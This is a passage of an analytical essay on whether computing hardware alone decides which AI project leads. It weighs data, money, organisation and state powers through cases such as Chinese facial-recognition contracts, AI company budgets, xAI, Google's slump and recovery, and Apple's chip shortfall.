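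Kim and colleagues gave an existing model with about 3 billion parameters further training on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but the comparison is too generous because the ensemble used better training settings as well as more compute. One of these settings, which needed no extra compute, accounts for about two-fifths of the ensemble's improvement over a model trained on the same 4 billion tokens in the usual way.

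These methods do not remove the need for data. In the formula above, even an infinitely large network has a loss of 3.43, and the best method only lowers this limit to 3.17. The trends fitted by Kim and colleagues imply a limit of about 1.9 with unlimited text. Compute can therefore replace text up to a point, after which only more text or a better method will help. The experiments were also very small. The gains persisted as the supply of text rose from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion, about 9,000 times the larger amount.

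Premise 2 is reasonably well supported for ordinary text. The text costs little under current law, and a project with many chips can get more out of it than a project with few. Government records are a harder case, because a company cannot collect them from the web and may not be able to generate anything similar.

### What police cameras did for Chinese companies

Facial recognition in China provides the best direct evidence that state data helps companies. Police forces there film the streets, and the companies that write their recognition software get access to the video. Police contracts also bring money, contacts and prestige, so a company may do well after winning one for reasons unrelated to the data. To separate the effect of the data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared police contracts that came with more video to those that came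 with less.

They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to an official register of new software. For each company's first police contract, they counted how many high-resolution cameras the local authorities had already bought, relative to population. They called the contract data-rich if the area was above the median on this measure, and data-scarce if it was below. Of the companies that started with a police contract, 387 had a data-rich one and 532 a data-scarce one. In simplified form, they estimated

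products = company + period + a(T) + b(T) × rich + error

Here T is the time since the contract, and "rich" is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The company term removes lasting differences between companies, and the period term removes changes that affect them all, such as a national subsidy. a(T) includes any benefit that comes with every police contract, including money, and b(T) is the extra benefit of a data-rich contract.

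Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) than they would have with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20% on their earlier output. These products were for customers such as shops, so the companies' work went beyond what the police had ordered. They also released 2.9 more products for government use.

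This result could still be due to money if data-rich contracts were worth more or came from richer cities. Beraja and colleagues therefore controlled for contract value, local income and the tasks specified in the contract, and the estimate barely changed. The effect also remained when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they included only companies working outside their home province, where political connections should matter less. To test whether prestige explained the result, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, and still found an effect. Before the contracts, the two groups had released software at similar rates.

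The comparison is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the effect is modest. After a data-scarce contract, the estimated gain was 5.8 commercial products over three years, so the additional video raised the gain by about a third. The 5.8 may include ordinary growth and the benefit of the smaller amount of video, as well as the effect of the money. Beraja and colleagues could see how many cameras the area had, but not how much video each company received. They also counted products, which is a loose measure of the quality of a company's technology.

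In a related study, the same economists found that companies selling facial recognition to the police also exported more software. Laursen reports in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that the economists suspected access to real-world data might be the reason.

State data would probably help a general language model less than it helped facial recognition. Street video is what a company needs to train facial recognition, and in China it had no close private substitute. Beraja and colleagues point out that more state data may add nothing if private data can replace it well enough. A language model learns from a huge range of material, most of which did not come from the state, so one more source usually makes less difference. Making a fifth more products over three years is also far from having the most capable model in the world. Beraja and colleagues suggest that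 their result might apply to health records and satellite data, but these uses are also fairly specific.

### Tax, health and scientific records

Access to a government's tax records would probably do little to put one of two evenly matched leading AI laboratories ahead of the other. Americans file about 160 million individual tax returns a year. If each came to 1,000 tokens, a year's returns would be about 1% of the text that trained DeepSeek-V3, and most of it would be numbers in the same few boxes. The laboratory's models might get much better at detecting fraud or forecasting incomes, but they would not get noticeably better at programming or research.

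Health records are more promising. A national health service can link the symptoms, treatments and later illnesses of millions of people, and no company could gather that from the web. Delphi-2M, a model published in 2025, learned from the records of about 400,000 British volunteers to estimate a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases. It has around two million parameters, roughly a millionth as many as Kimi K3. A government with good records could therefore do valuable work in this field with hardly any chips, and even a vast data centre could not make up for a lack of records.

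Health records might also help a general model because they show what happened to each patient. A program could check the model's predictions against them, much as it checks answers in mathematics. Developers could then train medical judgement without paying doctors to mark every answer. But a patient's outcome depends partly on luck, and nobody has shown that this training would make a model better outside medicine. Access is also difficult, even for the state. In 2025 England's health service paused an AI project that used the records of 57 million people after doctors' organisations objected.

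Science has the clearest examples of government-funded data making an AI system possible. AlphaFold 2 learned from a public archive of protein structures that scientists had built up over decades, largely with government money. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from about 40 years of weather records compiled by a European intergovernmental centre. Neither system could have worked without this data, but it is open to every laboratory, as web text is.

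Unpublished data could give one AI developer a lead. The US government's Genesis Mission aims to make more of its national laboratories' data available for AI. Records of failed experiments may be the most useful, because scientists seldom publish them, so models can learn little about them from journals. A developer with sole access to decades of results on battery materials, for example, might be far ahead in that field within a year, but its models might be no better at unrelated tasks such as writing software.

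## Money

Premise 3 is that money matters only because it buys compute. This is harder to test than the premises about people and data, because a project can spend money on almost anything, including chips. Money is not itself computing hardware, but if we classify it by what it buys, money spent on chips counts as hardware.

Whether money is a counterexample to the hardware-only claim depends on whether we classify it by what it is or by what it buys. If we classify it by what it is, money is not hardware, and the claim is false because a project that receives $10 billion can buy chips and go faster. If we classify it by what it buys, money spent on chips counts as hardware, money spent on salaries counts as talent, and nothing is left over to count as money. Money could then never be a counterexample, so the claim would be true by definition on this point, and we couldn't use it to learn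 whether rich projects do better than poor ones.

A more useful test compares two projects that will have the same chips for the next year, one of which receives an extra billion dollars that it cannot spend on compute. If premise 3 is right, that project should gain little from the money. How much it would gain depends on what else AI projects have to pay for.

### Where the money goes

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of developing four older models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. The estimates included experiments and failed attempts, and counted the value the hardware lost while in use for each model. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64% of the cost, research staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. Much of the staff cost was company shares, and without those, staff made up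 a third or less of the total.

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the cost of hardware over the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million, and the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284. The staff's share of the development cost hardly changed. An elasticity of substitution of 1 would produce constant shares, but two models are far too few to establish that the elasticity is 1.

The staff figures are also rough. For most of the models, Cottier and colleagues guessed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the model, at a median cost of $330,000 a year. If the true fraction was two-fifths, a staff share of 40% would become 57%.

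The compute figures may be too low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. That implies a multiple of about four to ten, although their totals include basic research and models that the companies never released.

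More recent figures cover whole companies. Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the prospectuses the companies published before selling shares in January 2026. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, which are less reliable.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
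| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | | 27% | 15% |

Compute accounted for 57 to 70% of spending at all three companies. If we count only staff and research compute, staff made up about a quarter at MiniMax and Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic, which is close to the older estimates. Some of those employees work in sales or administration, so the share for researchers is lower. The breakdown has no separate line for data, and Cottier and colleagues also left out the cost of acquiring it.

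Anthropic has since grown much larger. It spent $8.9 billion, or 53% of its operating expenses, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it spent nearly $10 billion (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That was about 57% of its operating expenses, or nearly two-thirds excluding a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

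SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, spends on a similar scale. Its AI division had $16.44 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $10 billion, because SpaceX is paying up front for equipment that will last for years, while Anthropic mostly rents. For example, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the hardware's loss of value during the training run, plus energy, came to only about $40 million.

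These figures do not show how the leading companies divide their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues list the shares going to people, data, experimental compute and inference compute for research among the biggest unknowns in the economics of AI progress. They found no data on the share going to inference compute.

### Small bills can still matter

An input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of the cost. A project might spend $1 billion a year, including $50 million on electricity. Halving the electricity would leave half the chips without power, so the project would lose about half its computing. If an input's elasticity equaled its budget share, output would fall by only 3.4%, because 0.5^0.05 is about 0.966.

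The rule fails here because it applies only to small changes at a project that can buy as much of every input as it wants at the going price. A company waiting for a grid connection cannot do that. Cottier and colleagues likewise warn that regulation and logistics could make power a bottleneck even though it is a small part of the cost.

The same caution applies to staff and data. MiniMax spends three times as much on research compute as on staff, but this doesn't mean that its staff contribute a third as much. If the best researchers are too scarce to hire at ordinary salaries, payroll understates the value of hiring more of them, as Meta's offers to individual researchers suggest.

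### What money does besides buying chips

A team that received its chips free would still have large bills. Suppose a donor gives a team 100,000 H100 chips, worth about $3 billion. With cooling and networking, the chips might need 150 megawatts of electricity, which would cost about $100 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Three hundred staff at $1 million each would bring the total to about $400 million a year. For a team with no income, premise 3 is false, because without that money the team couldn't power the chips or pay people to use them.

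It is much closer to the truth for a leading company. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Another billion dollars that it couldn't spend on compute would probably make little difference, since it can already afford almost any researcher it could hire or dataset it could buy.

Money also lets a project run at a loss. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent more than $11 for every dollar of revenue. MiniMax spent about $6 per dollar of revenue over the first nine months of that year, and Anthropic spent a little over $2 over the whole year. Without investors, all three would have had to cut their research to what customer revenue could cover.

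The ability to borrow and make credible promises may be worth more than cash. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, about a third of what it owes by the end of 2030. Its suppliers evidently expect its revenue to keep growing.

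Signing early also makes compute cheaper. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter and told investors that it cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year deals (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic did not say how much more. If long-term contracts had cost a third less, it would have saved $1.7 billion, about three times its operating loss for the quarter.

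To help pay for all this, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (17 November 2026). The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

Long contracts and share sales help a project get more compute or cheaper compute, so they fit premise 3. But they also show that a project's current chips are a poor guide to what it will have in three years. A government that seized a data centre would get the machines in it, but would still have to pay for the next generation.

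Money also pays for mistakes. Of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, according to Denain and Wu. Much of the rest paid for useful experiments, but some must have gone to ideas that failed. A rival with $500 million could have matched OpenAI's final runs only if it had already known what would work.

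A company with enough money can try again when a finished model disappoints. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers less than five months later. After Llama 4 did badly, Meta's advertising profits paid for its new AI laboratory. A start-up that had spent most of its money on either model might not have been able to afford another attempt. Failed runs use up machine time as well as money, so a project with free chips could also try again if it could keep paying its staff.

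Money is most clearly a form of compute when a company earns it by selling AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute makes the models better. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside companies. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's threefold. A government project without customers would lack this loop, but it could use tax money instead.

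More money buys more chips only if chips are available. Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that Anthropic's expansion makes finance unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The limit may instead be manufacturing. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) describes the supply of chips and memory as the emerging constraint on SpaceX's plans.

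For now, one company can get around a shortage by outbidding others. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies still use a minority of the world's AI compute, so their use can grow faster than the total supply. Once they use most of it, extra money will mainly raise prices, unless it also pays for new factories.

### xAI, a rich latecomer

Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after OpenAI began. It raised $12 billion in 2024 and built a data centre called Colossus in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By xAI's account, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. The speed was partly due to gas turbines, which xAI brought in while it waited for more power from the grid and which a poorer company might not have been able to afford. Musk's long experience of building factories quickly also helped.

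xAI's Grok 4 came within 2.6 points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Reasoning models were improving fast enough to cover that gap in about two months, and one of those months was the difference in release dates. xAI had therefore gone from nothing to nearly matching the frontier in a little over two years. This is probably the best evidence that a government or company with enough money can enter late.

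xAI spent heavily to catch up. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company was using up about $1 billion a month, and Grok 4 probably needed several times as much training compute as GPT-5. A project with less money and better methods might have reached the same point for less, but xAI could afford to be inefficient.

xAI got near the frontier but did not take the lead. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late November, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. A shortage of chips may be part of the reason, since Epoch AI estimates that xAI was probably only fifth in compute at the end of 2025. But it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because xAI's owner now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

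The contract with Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, though either side can cancel it. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of the SpaceX AI division's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The deal partly resembles a swap test, because chips moved from one frontier developer to another that was willing to pay more for them. Anthropic presumably expects to earn more from those chips than SpaceX could by using them for its own models. This could be because Anthropic has better researchers and methods, or because it has many customers, who need compute whether or not it helps research. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, so the company may also have lost know-how that money could not easily replace.

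xAI's history therefore supports premise 3 up to a point. Money took it close to the frontier quickly, mostly by way of chips. Tens of billions of dollars more have not put it ahead, but they also bought mostly chips, so this counts against the hardware-only claim as much as it counts against the power of money.

### State money in Chinese AI companies

In China, national and local governments run venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that these investments have increased rapidly since 2014, and that their growth gradually overtook that of private funds.

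*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compares how government and private funds invest in AI companies. Government funds spread their money more widely across China and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand, for example because they had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, reports that 71% of the AI companies that received both kinds of money got the government's first.

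Beraja and colleagues interpret this partly as a way of overcoming investors' lack of information. Officials may know more about companies in their own city than distant investors do, and other investors can take their decision to invest as a sign that a company is worth considering. If so, government money attracted private money, which a gift of chips might not have done.

The faster growth is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that goes from two products to four has grown by 100%, while one that goes from 20 to 25 has grown by 25%, so companies that start with little software tend to show faster percentage growth anyway. Government funds may also come first simply because they invest at an earlier stage. SCCEI considers it unclear whether the resulting innovation justifies the cost. The typical company in such a study is also far from the frontier, so its main problem may well be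 a shortage of cash.

Z.ai is a more relevant case. In March 2025, state-backed investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about $250 million in it, equal to 80% of what it spent in the first half of that year. The money helped it survive heavy losses, and it went on to produce some of the best open-weight models, though it did not catch up with the American leaders.

China's richest technology companies are the closest example of AI developers that have plenty of money but cannot buy enough compute. In November 2025 Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, said it would invest less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could still pay for researchers and data, but the best Chinese models remained months behind the world's best.

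## Organisation

Tencent had money but could not buy enough chips. Google had both, along with data and staff. Yet it fell behind OpenAI in 2022 and fell behind again in 2026, so the way it used its resources is an obvious possible cause.

Organisation means who decides what a project tries, who gets the compute, and how long the project pursues a failing idea. It differs from talent because the same people can do better or worse under different management. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed this in the textile industry in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian plants, and the consultants introduced routines such as recording defects and servicing machines on schedule. The plants kept their owners and much the same machines and workers, but productivity rose 17% in the first year. Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI companies.

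Premise 4 is that large organisations gain nothing from being large. It could be true even if organisation matters a great deal, because a small team may be at least as well organised as a government.

### What size does to decisions

Large organisations often require several people to approve a project. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two approval systems in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor takes a rejected idea to another company.

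Suppose researchers propose 100 ideas, of which ten are good. Each of two reviewers approves 80% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

| | Good ideas tried | Bad ideas tried |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers must approve | 6.4 | 8.1 |
| Either reviewer can approve | 9.6 | 45.9 |

The looser rule finds 3.2 more good ideas but requires 41 more trials. If a trial costs $1 million, each extra good idea costs about $13 million, which is cheap for a company that spends billions on research. If a trial costs $500 million, each extra idea costs $6.4 billion. Strict review therefore makes sense for a final training run but is a poor way to choose early experiments. A large organisation harms itself by using the same procedure for both.

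Incentives can make reviewers even more cautious. A manager who expects blame for a failure and little credit for a success will choose safe projects. Yudkowsky's complaint about senior people therefore applies to companies as well as governments. A successful company also has products to protect. Google's search business brought in about $162 billion in 2022. A chatbot that earned $10 billion a year but cost Search a tenth of its revenue would have left Google about $6 billion worse off, while OpenAI, which had no search engine, would have kept all $10 billion. Dias (2026), in *Nothing Is On Fire At Google*, argues that this incentive may still hold Google back despite its data, chips and huge audience.

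Size has advantages too. If each idea has a 2% chance of working, a company that tries ten has an 18% chance of at least one success, and a company that tries 100 has an 87% chance. A large company can also afford specialised infrastructure. Google has used AI chips it designed itself since 2015, a programme few start-ups could have paid for. But both advantages depend mostly on hardware, so a small team with the same chips would share them if it had enough people or AI agents to run the experiments.

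Large engineering teams and large numbers of users are a better challenge to premise 4. Google can have its own programmers test a model before the public sees it, as it did with Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of these programmers said the model struggled with front-end design and did better on benchmarks than in real use. Google disputed that the model underperformed at coding. Programmers' complaints are useful only if managers act on them.

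### Google before ChatGPT

Google published the transformer in 2017. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. It had trained PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, eight times as many as OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Almost eight months later, OpenAI, which had fewer than 400 employees, released ChatGPT. Google had no comparable product open to the public at the time.

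Google could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) write in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but that Google would not allow its release for fear of disrupting its main business. By 2020, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built another chatbot, Meena, at Google. Google did not release it either, and in 2021 the two left to found Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public two months before ChatGPT. The same people released a product sooner than they could at Google, and with far fewer chips, which is good evidence that Google's management had been the obstacle.

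But a company can be slow to release a model without being slow to build one. OpenAI's lead in capability became clear only in March 2023 with GPT-4, which probably used about eight times as much training compute as PaLM. Google announced its competitor, Gemini Ultra, nine months later. Google had plenty of chips in early 2023, but it had not yet devoted enough of them to a single model.

One reason may be that Google had two laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, each building its own language models. In March 2022 DeepMind published its rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Within a week, Google's other researchers described PaLM, which they had trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have produced a better model with about a quarter of the parameters and nearly four times as much text. But PaLM's training was probably well under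 way before DeepMind had its result, so the division between the laboratories may not be to blame. OpenAI, which had only one laboratory, had also trained GPT-3 on too little text.

Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer, so OpenAI's success in 2022 and 2023 is roughly what the hardware-only claim predicts for a small, able team with enough chips. Google's failure counts somewhat against forecasting by the number of chips, but it supports premise 4, because Google's size had not helped it.

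### Ahead in 2025, behind in 2026

Google merged its two laboratories in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) describes the earlier DeepMind as a semi-autonomous laboratory that published papers and had never shipped a consumer product. The merged laboratory concentrated on one main family of models, Gemini.

A Gemini model first led Epoch AI's index almost two years later, in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, two points above OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's o3 overtook it 16 days later. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was four points above GPT-5, but GPT-5 was about three and a half months older, and the frontier was gaining about four points over a period that long. Google had caught up, and was ahead mainly because its model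 was newer.

The recovery didn't last. By August 2026 Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and reported that Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 5 August Google gave Hassabis's job to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's former chief technology officer. Jeff Dean, who had started Google's chip programme, left to found a company with three other leading researchers. Kan and colleagues blamed a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture, and put Google's chances of returning to the frontier at zero.

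Less than eight weeks later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. It scored 53 on a combined index of tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) had also been too pessimistic. It had given such a release only a 10% chance of happening by a date five months after Argon's actual general release in October.

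Argon did not put Google clearly in front. FutureSearch notes that Argon entered the index in ninth place, presumably because Google's rivals had several models each. It also used more text than GPT-6 Astra to reach the same score, averaging 62,000 tokens per task against Astra's 27,000.

The merger alone cannot explain this history, because the same merged laboratory, under the same chief executive, produced arguably the best model in the world in November 2025 and was far behind nine months later. Nor can the new management take all the credit for Argon. FutureSearch reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had confirmed in July that the model's large training run had begun. The effect of the departures is also unclear, since the researchers who left in August may already have done their part of the work.

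A shortage of chips at Alphabet probably did not cause the slump. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* reports that Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital equipment in 2026, mostly for AI compute. That is about twice the $91.4 billion of 2025. But Google's researchers may not have received enough of this compute. Kan and colleagues estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of the AI chips it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, and it rents out many more. They conclude that the cloud business has won the internal fight over compute.

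Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the opposite in an October interview. He called enough compute for frontier AI non-negotiable and said the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to provide it, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview. He added that some scarcity was good for researchers because it pushed them towards more efficient methods. Pichai had good reason to reassure people after the summer, and outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips. Both accounts could be true if Google sold chips under long contracts and later regretted how few were left.

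Google's Argon model scored above the trend on an internal index of capabilities, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

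This is weak evidence about organisation. Google did not say how much of the gain came from each cause, and "organisational investment" could mean better decisions or more staff. Google also treats AI-driven acceleration of research as a safety risk, so it had some reason to explain the gain by something else.

By late November, Kavukcuoglu was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have become more helpful in the weeks after the report, or it may have helped all along without changing the overall pace much.

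Google's history shows that a company can own enormous amounts of computing hardware and still fall behind. It cannot show how much the improvement in management contributed, because the compute, staff and methods changed at the same time. Google's size probably helped it survive being behind for most of two years, cancelling a model and starting again, which would have ruined most start-ups.

### Apple's missing chips

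Apple had the money to compete in AI but chose not to spend much of it on chips. *The New York Times* reported in April 2025 that Apple's head of AI, John Giannandrea, had asked for a larger chip budget in early 2023. Apple's data centres then had about 50,000 graphics chips that were more than five years old. The chief executive, Tim Cook, approved a doubling of the budget, but the finance chief cut the increase to less than half of what Cook had approved and encouraged the team to use its existing chips more efficiently.

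Apple spent about $77 billion buying back its own shares in its 2023 financial year. One per cent of that would have bought roughly 26,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

In March 2025 Apple postponed the improved Siri voice assistant it had announced the previous summer. The *Times* described a dispute between two executives over who should be responsible for Siri's new abilities. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini models.

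In a study that measured only compute, Apple's weak models would appear to result from its lack of modern chips, but a management decision caused that shortage. Apple's case doesn't show that more chips would have been wasted, because Giannandrea's team might have done well with twice the budget.

### Can anyone buy or order good organisation?

Premise 4 would be doubtful if a government could buy good organisation as it buys chips, but Google's purchases suggest that this is difficult. According to LabIndex, Google paid about $650 million for DeepMind in 2014. It got outstanding research, but needed nine years and a merger to turn the laboratory into a maker of consumer products. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back, but he had left again by July 2026.

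Microsoft did better by letting OpenAI's managers keep deciding what to try. From 2019 onwards it invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied the computers and gained the right to use the models. A government could make a similar deal, but the company would then provide the good organisation, and the government would contribute only money and chips, which is all it can contribute under premise 4.

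A buyer also has to recognise good organisation, which is hard from outside. Kan and colleagues study the industry professionally, yet their assessment of Google looked wrong within two months. A single model's results are a poor guide too, because efficiency varies so much between one company's models.

A company can easily order a reorganisation, as Google did in 2023, but it may take years to work. The improvements can also fade. When Bloom and colleagues returned to the Indian plants nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Those practices were well understood, whereas nobody has a tested set of rules for running a frontier AI laboratory.

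Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union and later became the prime minister's chief adviser, thinks governments are especially bad at organisation. In *On the referendum #31* (2019) he argues that the limit on governments' use of new technology is "not the technology but management and operational ideas", which are very hard to change quickly. He says bureaucracies slow things down and exclude unusual people to protect established interests. His main historical example is the tank, which Britain and France knew was possible after the First World War. For 20 years their bureaucracies kept them from working out how to use tanks well, and in 1940 Germany defeated France with faster methods.

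Cummings's recent example is Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse video from drones. The department usually takes years to buy technology and passes each project from one office to the next. For Maven, the deputy secretary of defense set up a team of six people, none of them AI experts, with a memo in April 2017. The team recruited companies and academics, had people label more than 150,000 images, and repeatedly tested prototypes with the analysts who would use them. The software was supporting real missions by December, about six months after funding began.

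Both examples also suggest a reply to Cummings. The German army was part of a government, so the tank shows that some governments manage new technology better than others. And if a single memo could free Maven from the normal procedures, a government can sometimes improve organisation by order. Cummings partly accepts this. He thinks innovation is more likely when a new body gets the job, as with the Manhattan Project, and governments can create new bodies.

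But Maven had an easier task than a frontier AI project. It applied methods that companies and universities had already developed, and its users could tell within weeks whether the software was counting cars correctly. The head of a frontier project has to choose between research ideas whose value may not be clear for years, and may have to defend a training run that cost half a billion dollars and produced a disappointing model. If that person's authority comes from a memo, the next deputy secretary can revoke it.

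## Powers that only governments have

A government can change the law to suit an AI project, which no company can do. It can also make suppliers serve the project first, let rival companies merge, and stop other countries from buying chips. If premise 5 is right, these powers help a project only to the extent that they get it more computing hardware. The table sorts the main powers by that test.

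| State power | What it could do for a project | Does it work only through compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, land and electricity | Let it run more chips sooner | Yes |
| Priority orders to suppliers | Put it first in line for chips and power equipment | Mostly, though orders could also cover models and data |
| Export controls on chips | Slow down foreign rivals | Yes, by reducing the rivals' compute |
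| Pooling companies' chips | Allow larger training runs and more experiments | Yes |
| Pooling companies' staff | Combine methods that each company keeps secret | No |
| Protection against spies | Stop rivals from copying its models and methods | No |
| Immigration rules | Let in foreign researchers or keep them out | No |

### Electricity, land and local voters

China can offer its AI developers more electricity than the United States can. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and that its power generation grows five times as much each year as America's. But Chinese developers have too few chips to take full advantage of this electricity.

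American developers can buy chips, but finding sites for data centres may be getting harder. Towns and counties control much of land use, and on 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 40 results in favour of limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain large developments.

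Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. That much power can run and cool about 17,000 H100 chips, a sixth of xAI's first batch in Memphis. Voters' worries included water, noise and the strain on local grids.

These votes probably won't stop much construction by themselves, since developers can go elsewhere and some of the measures were only advisory. But in a poll taken the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, so the opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted. Much of a government's power to help with construction lies in removing obstacles that other parts of government created. For example, local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, which would give a federal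 project an advantage over a company. To use that advantage, elected politicians would have to override voters who had just made their views clear.

### Who gets the chips

The best-known proposal to use state powers for AI is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 commission members voted for the report.

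The commission recommended that Congress fund the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels for defence orders.

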